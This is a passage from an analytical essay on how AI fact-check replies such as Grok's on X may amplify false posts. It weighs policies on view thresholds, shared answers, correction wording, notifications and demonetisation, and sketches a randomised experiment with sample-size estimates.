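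Demoting only posts with displayed notes would be safer but would cover far fewer posts. At the rates Wack and Warren found, about 34 of the 486 posts that Grok called false would have a note, along with 8 of the 514 it called true. X could adopt only the milder part of Meta's policy and stop recommending posts with notes to people who don't follow the author. Followers would still see them, but a wrong note would still reduce a post's audience.

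### Waiting until a claim has spread

Grok could follow the newsroom rule about tipping points and reply publicly only after a claim has spread. Until then, it would answer the asker privately. This weakens the fourth premise because seeing a claim again probably does less harm to someone who has already seen it, and once a claim has spread, more of the reply's readers hold a false belief that it could correct.

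Nobody seems to have tested requiring a post to have a minimum number of views before an AI replies publicly. A minimum of 10,000 views would mainly prevent public replies under obscure posts. It would leave many threads unaffected, since half of those in Mei and colleagues' sample began with posts that had at least 39,304 views.

The size of the asker's audience also matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a request from an account with a million followers brings the flood photograph 10,000 more views. If the photograph had only 300 views before, nearly all of those people are new to the claim, but if it had 5 million, many of them have probably seen it already. A better rule would be to compare the asker's likely audience with the post's and answer privately when the asker's is much larger.

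A view threshold delays corrections. A post on its way to several million views may pass 10,000 within minutes, so its correction would lose little time. A local rumour might never reach 10,000, yet a false report of a burst dam matters most to the few thousand people who live below it. X could set a lower threshold for claims about immediate danger. It would also have to count views across all the posts that repeat a claim, or someone could post the same photograph from fifty accounts and stay under the limit on each.

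### One answer instead of hundreds

Many requests under the same post produce many AI replies, and each exchange adds activity to the post. Bobek and colleagues' sample probably contains only a small share of all requests, yet it still includes roughly two per questioned post.

X could publish one AI answer per post and show it privately to anyone who asked later, without publishing their question. Five hundred people could then check a claim without adding five hundred replies. The answer would also stay up if the first asker deleted their question, whereas many AI replies now disappear when the request is deleted.

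Showing everyone the same answer would also stop people from choosing the verdict they prefer, as they could under the airport video. But if X had picked one of Grok's early answers to that video at random, everyone would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing a wrong one. X could lower this risk by having the model draft several answers and publishing the majority verdict. If five drafts were each right 69 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 82 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because the errors usually aren't independent, since the drafts may rely on the same bad source.

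The shared answer would need regular updates. Bobek and colleagues suggest that AI replies refer to any existing Community Note, and X could rewrite the answer when a note appeared. X would also have to translate the answer, since more than half of the requests in their data weren't in English. The model should base the answer on the post rather than on the first person's question, because loaded wording in that question could bias the answer everyone else reads.

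### Wording the reply

The order of fact and myth in a correction seems to matter little, although guides to debunking often advise writers to state the fact first and mention the falsehood only once. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that compared corrections starting with the myth, corrections starting with the fact, and corrections giving only one of them. The format made little difference to people's beliefs. The clearest difference was in the fourth experiment, where starting with the myth worked better after a delay.

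Corrections may work better when people read them just after the claim. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines with "true" or "false" tags. Tags shown just after the headline reduced misjudgements a week later by 25.3 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for tags shown alongside it and 5.7 percent for tags shown before it.

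This favours a reply that people read after the claim. But a correction on the post that is a third as effective has the same total effect if it reaches three times as many people, and a displayed note usually reaches far more than three times as many people as a reply with 44 views. People may also read the note after the post, since the note appears beneath it.

There is still a good reason to start with the fact on X, which is that people who skim may read only the first few words. Suppose Grok answered the flood question like this:

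"No outlet has confirmed that a dam burst this morning. Reports suggest the viral image may be from an earlier flood."

A better version would be:

"This street flooded in November 2023, when the local paper printed this photo [link to the paper]. The water authority said at 2 p.m. today that all its dams are intact [link to the statement]. No dam burst there this morning."

The first version mentions a burst dam three times and never gives a clear verdict. The second mentions it once, explains where the picture came from and lets readers check both facts. Links to evidence probably help. In Altay, Andı and colleagues' experiment, user comments that linked to a fact-check were, on average, about twice as effective as those without one, though most of the individual results could be due to chance. Most of Grok's answers don't name a source or give a link.

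The reply shouldn't link to or quote the original post. People in the thread don't need either, and a quote shows the photograph to anyone who later sees the reply somewhere else. Without a link or quote, a screenshot of the reply may be hard to understand alone, so the reply's last sentence restates the claim.

Positive wording could help a correction reach more readers. Wack and Warren cite a survey experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with a correction that confirmed something true ("It is true that the dams are intact") than with one that rejected something false. But on X, engagement with the reply might also draw attention to the post above it.

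### Admitting doubt and confirming true posts

Bobek and colleagues recommend clear disclaimers about the uncertainty of AI answers. A disclaimer would help readers who trust Grok too much, but it could also make correct answers less convincing. In the older experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, people believed false headlines more when the AI's answer expressed uncertainty.

A reply could avoid some of this by separating what the AI has established from what it hasn't. "This photo is from 2023. I found no official report yet on the dam's condition today" gives readers a firm reason to distrust the post without overstating the evidence. This matters for many posts, since Wack and Warren found that Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0 percent of the posts it answered about and declined to judge 2.1 percent. When a Perplexity model checked a sample of the mixed verdicts, it judged the central claim accurate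 in 100 of the 167 cases it could resolve. Grok may have had good reason to object to a detail in those cases, but its verdict could lead readers to doubt a claim that was basically right.

Notes that confirm accurate posts address unfounded doubts about them, which none of the design choices about reach can fix. Wack and Warren suggest that platforms test displaying such notes if they meet the same standards of evidence and agreement as notes that call a post misleading. To display them, X would have to remove a filter from its scoring code. Facebook has done something similar by appending fact-check articles to posts that fact-checkers rated true, according to a January 2025 version of Meta's *How fact-checking works*.

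Readers may treat a confirmation as approval of everything the post implies. A note confirming that a flood photograph is real would make the post more misleading if the caption still falsely said the dam burst today. Confirmations would also take up raters' time, since contributors already write many of them.

### Telling people who saw the post earlier

Most corrections come too late for much of a post's audience, but a platform can notify people who interacted with the post. After a note appears on a post, Meta notifies some of the people who had already reposted it, commented on it or requested a note. Under its fact-checking programme, Meta also notifies people who shared a post that a fact-checker later rates. Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) announced a redesign of those notifications.

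Notifying people who replied to or reposted a post counters the third premise and also helps those who saw the post before anyone asked about it. The flood photograph in the earlier example had 750,000 views before its note. If 7,500 people had replied to it or reposted it, a third of them opened the notification, and c was 0.124, the notification would reduce the number of believers by about 310. A median AI reply reduces it by about 2 with c at 0.05. But many of those who replied may already have been sceptical, and people who believed the post and scrolled on would not be notified. No published experiment appears to have measured how these notifications affect belief.

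A notification also sends people back to the false post, though they have already seen it and would now see the note with it. A bigger problem is that a published note on Meta's platforms can disappear and reappear for two weeks as more ratings come in. If the platform notifies everyone immediately, it may later have to tell some of them that the note is gone. If it waits two weeks, many people will have forgotten the post or repeated the claim elsewhere. And if it sent a notification for every AI reply, people would probably soon ignore the notifications.

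### Taking away the money

Extra views can earn money for whoever posted the false claim. In October 2023 Musk announced that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn a share of revenue, to favour "accuracy over sensationalism" (Fortune, 2023). X has since closed that payment scheme, and its last day was 7 September 2026, according to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*. The rule still applies under the replacement scheme, where a post is ineligible if it has a helpful Community Note or contains misleading content, according to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*.

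X's new payment scheme pays authors for views by Premium subscribers in the home feed. If requests to Grok push a post into more feeds, its author can therefore earn more from it, unless X finds the post ineligible. X's rule against paying for posts with Community Notes reduces the reward for provoking corrections, though it doesn't stop anyone from seeing the post. An AI reply calling the post false doesn't trigger this rule. Because X pays every two weeks, it could also cancel what a post earned before its note appeared.

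Little public evidence shows how strictly X applies the rule. In March 2026 X added a 90-day suspension from payments for people who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so, and said it would use notes to help find them. X didn't respond when the news agency AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments, according to Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* (2026). A researcher at ISD told AFP that the policy didn't seem to have discouraged people.

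Even if strictly enforced, a rule that relied only on displayed notes would miss many posts. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found 11 posts with displayed notes about misleading or unlabelled AI images and videos of the Iran war, with more than 36 million views. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views, had proposed notes that X hadn't displayed. Such a rule would cover about 43 percent of the views in this sample.

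Outsiders can't easily check the payments. For its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), Science Feedback couldn't get monetisation data for X or three of the other five platforms it studied. On YouTube, an estimated 81 percent of eligible low-credibility channels earned money, compared with 90 percent of high-credibility ones. On Facebook, the figures were 22 and 51 percent.

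Since May 2025, users of the Chinese platform Weibo have been able to earn between 5 and 50 yuan for an approved annotation, Weibo's version of a Community Note. Weibo can also redirect advertising revenue from a misleading post to the person who corrected it. It pays only for the first approved annotation on a post, and for no more than three per account each day.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, compared the 90 days after the change with a forecast based on the 90 days before. The number of contributors and annotations rose sharply, and quality stayed close to the forecast. But it was unclear whether the payments led Weibo to display more annotations, and each annotation got less engagement than expected. Of the 42,853 annotations they studied from 2023 to 2026, only 7.9 percent were on display when they collected the data. That figure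 may understate the programme's success, because 34.7 percent of the annotations belonged to posts that were no longer accessible, some of which users may have deleted after a correction. As with AI note writers on X, producing more drafts doesn't help much if review can't keep up.

### Choices that work against each other

A threshold that delays a correction weakens its effect more when the correction is prominent. If an AI answer attached to the post halves later reposts, delaying it from five hours after posting to nine shrinks the reduction in total reposts from 25 percent to about 17 percent. If the answer is a reply that 44 people see, the same delay makes almost no difference to the post's spread. X could therefore delay ordinary replies, but should be more reluctant to delay anything it attaches to the post.

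Private answers can also make it harder for the public to notice a false claim. Indicator's tracker finds widely questioned posts by counting public requests, and researchers have used the same requests to study Grok. If questions went private, X would need to publish anonymous counts for each post. Those counts shouldn't affect the feed, but AI note writers could still use them to choose which posts to write notes on.

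Stronger actions against a post should require stronger evidence that it is false. X could ignore fact-check requests when ranking posts, or combine repeated answers, without knowing whether a post is true. Demoting a post or taking away its author's income does more damage if the verdict is wrong, so these penalties should require at least a displayed note or a professional fact-check. That would leave most false posts unpenalised, but a looser rule based on Grok's verdicts would penalise one accurate post for every four false ones.

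### An experiment on ranking

The experiment suggested earlier, in which X withholds public AI replies at random, would show whether those replies bring a post more views. When someone first asked Grok about a post, X would randomly assign the post to one of two groups. Grok would answer all questions about posts in one group publicly, as usual, and all questions about posts in the other group privately. X would then compare how many views the posts in each group gained over the next 48 hours.

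X has to assign whole posts to have answers shown or withheld, because withholding one of fifty answers in a thread would change very little. It should also count only the views after the first request, since the answer can't have caused earlier ones. The earlier views can help predict how many more the post would gain without an answer.

To measure the effect of the requests as well, X could give a random group of posts a button that keeps both the question and the reply private. For a third group, X could keep requests and replies public but exclude them from the ranking data. Comparing that group with ordinary threads would show how much of any increase in a post's spread came from ranking and how much from people finding the post through the request or reply.

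The ranking model learns from posts in all the groups, so this test could miss effects that build up slowly through training. X could measure those by training two versions of the model, one with fact-check requests in its data and one without, and randomly assigning users to them. It would then compare how often each version showed the questioned posts.

For the test of public answers, a standard approximation for the number of posts needed in each group is

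n = 16 × (s / d)²

where

- s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of later views, after adjusting for earlier views;
- d is the difference in that logarithm that the test should detect, which is about 0.05 for a 5 percent increase.

The 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. If s is 1, which is only a guess, the test needs these numbers:

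| Increase in later views | Posts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,800 |
| 5% | about 6,700 |
| 1% | about 162,000 |
| 0.5% | about 643,000 |

Small increases in views matter. If a post with 39,304 views gets a quarter of them after the request, it gets about 9,800 later views. The earlier break-even point of 138 extra views is only 1.4 percent of those later views, and a test would need about 82,000 posts per group to detect an increase that small.

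X has enough posts for such a test. Wack and Warren's 10 percent sample included requests about 39,186 posts in two months. Many posts attract several requests, so the full number for their four phrases was probably somewhat under 390,000. Two months would be enough to detect an increase of 1.4 percent, and perhaps 1 percent, but not 0.5 percent. The test might take longer now that fewer people can tag Grok.

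The logarithm of views measures the effect on a typical post, but the harm could come from a few very large threads. Measuring total views with the same precision would require many more posts. If the standard deviation of later views were ten times their average, X would need about 160,000 posts per group to detect a 10 percent change in the total. X should therefore report the largest threads separately, with a wide margin of error.

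Only X can run the full experiment. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large platforms, but not turn off Grok's answers. With minute-by-minute data on views, they could still use natural experiments. X limits Grok's answers when demand is high, so researchers could compare similar posts that users asked Grok about just before and just after a limit began. These limits depend on how busy Grok is, not on whether a particular post is about to spread, but researchers would have to account for news events that affect both.

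Getting the data would be difficult. Science Feedback asked all six platforms in its study for random samples of public posts under Article 40.12 of the Digital Services Act, and only LinkedIn supplied one. Science Feedback collected its X data using the site's search function and outside tools.

Outside researchers could run a smaller experiment without X's help. They would collect dubious posts that nobody had asked Grok about, use a Premium account to tag Grok under a random half, and compare the two halves' public view counts two days later. On the assumptions above, about 13,400 posts in total would be enough to detect a 5 percent increase in views. This experiment would measure the combined effect of the request and the answer, unlike one that withheld answers. The researchers would have to follow X's rules on automation, and the results would apply mainly to askers with audiences like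 theirs. The experiment could also spread some of the false posts, so the researchers should leave out dangerous claims and stop early if views rose sharply.
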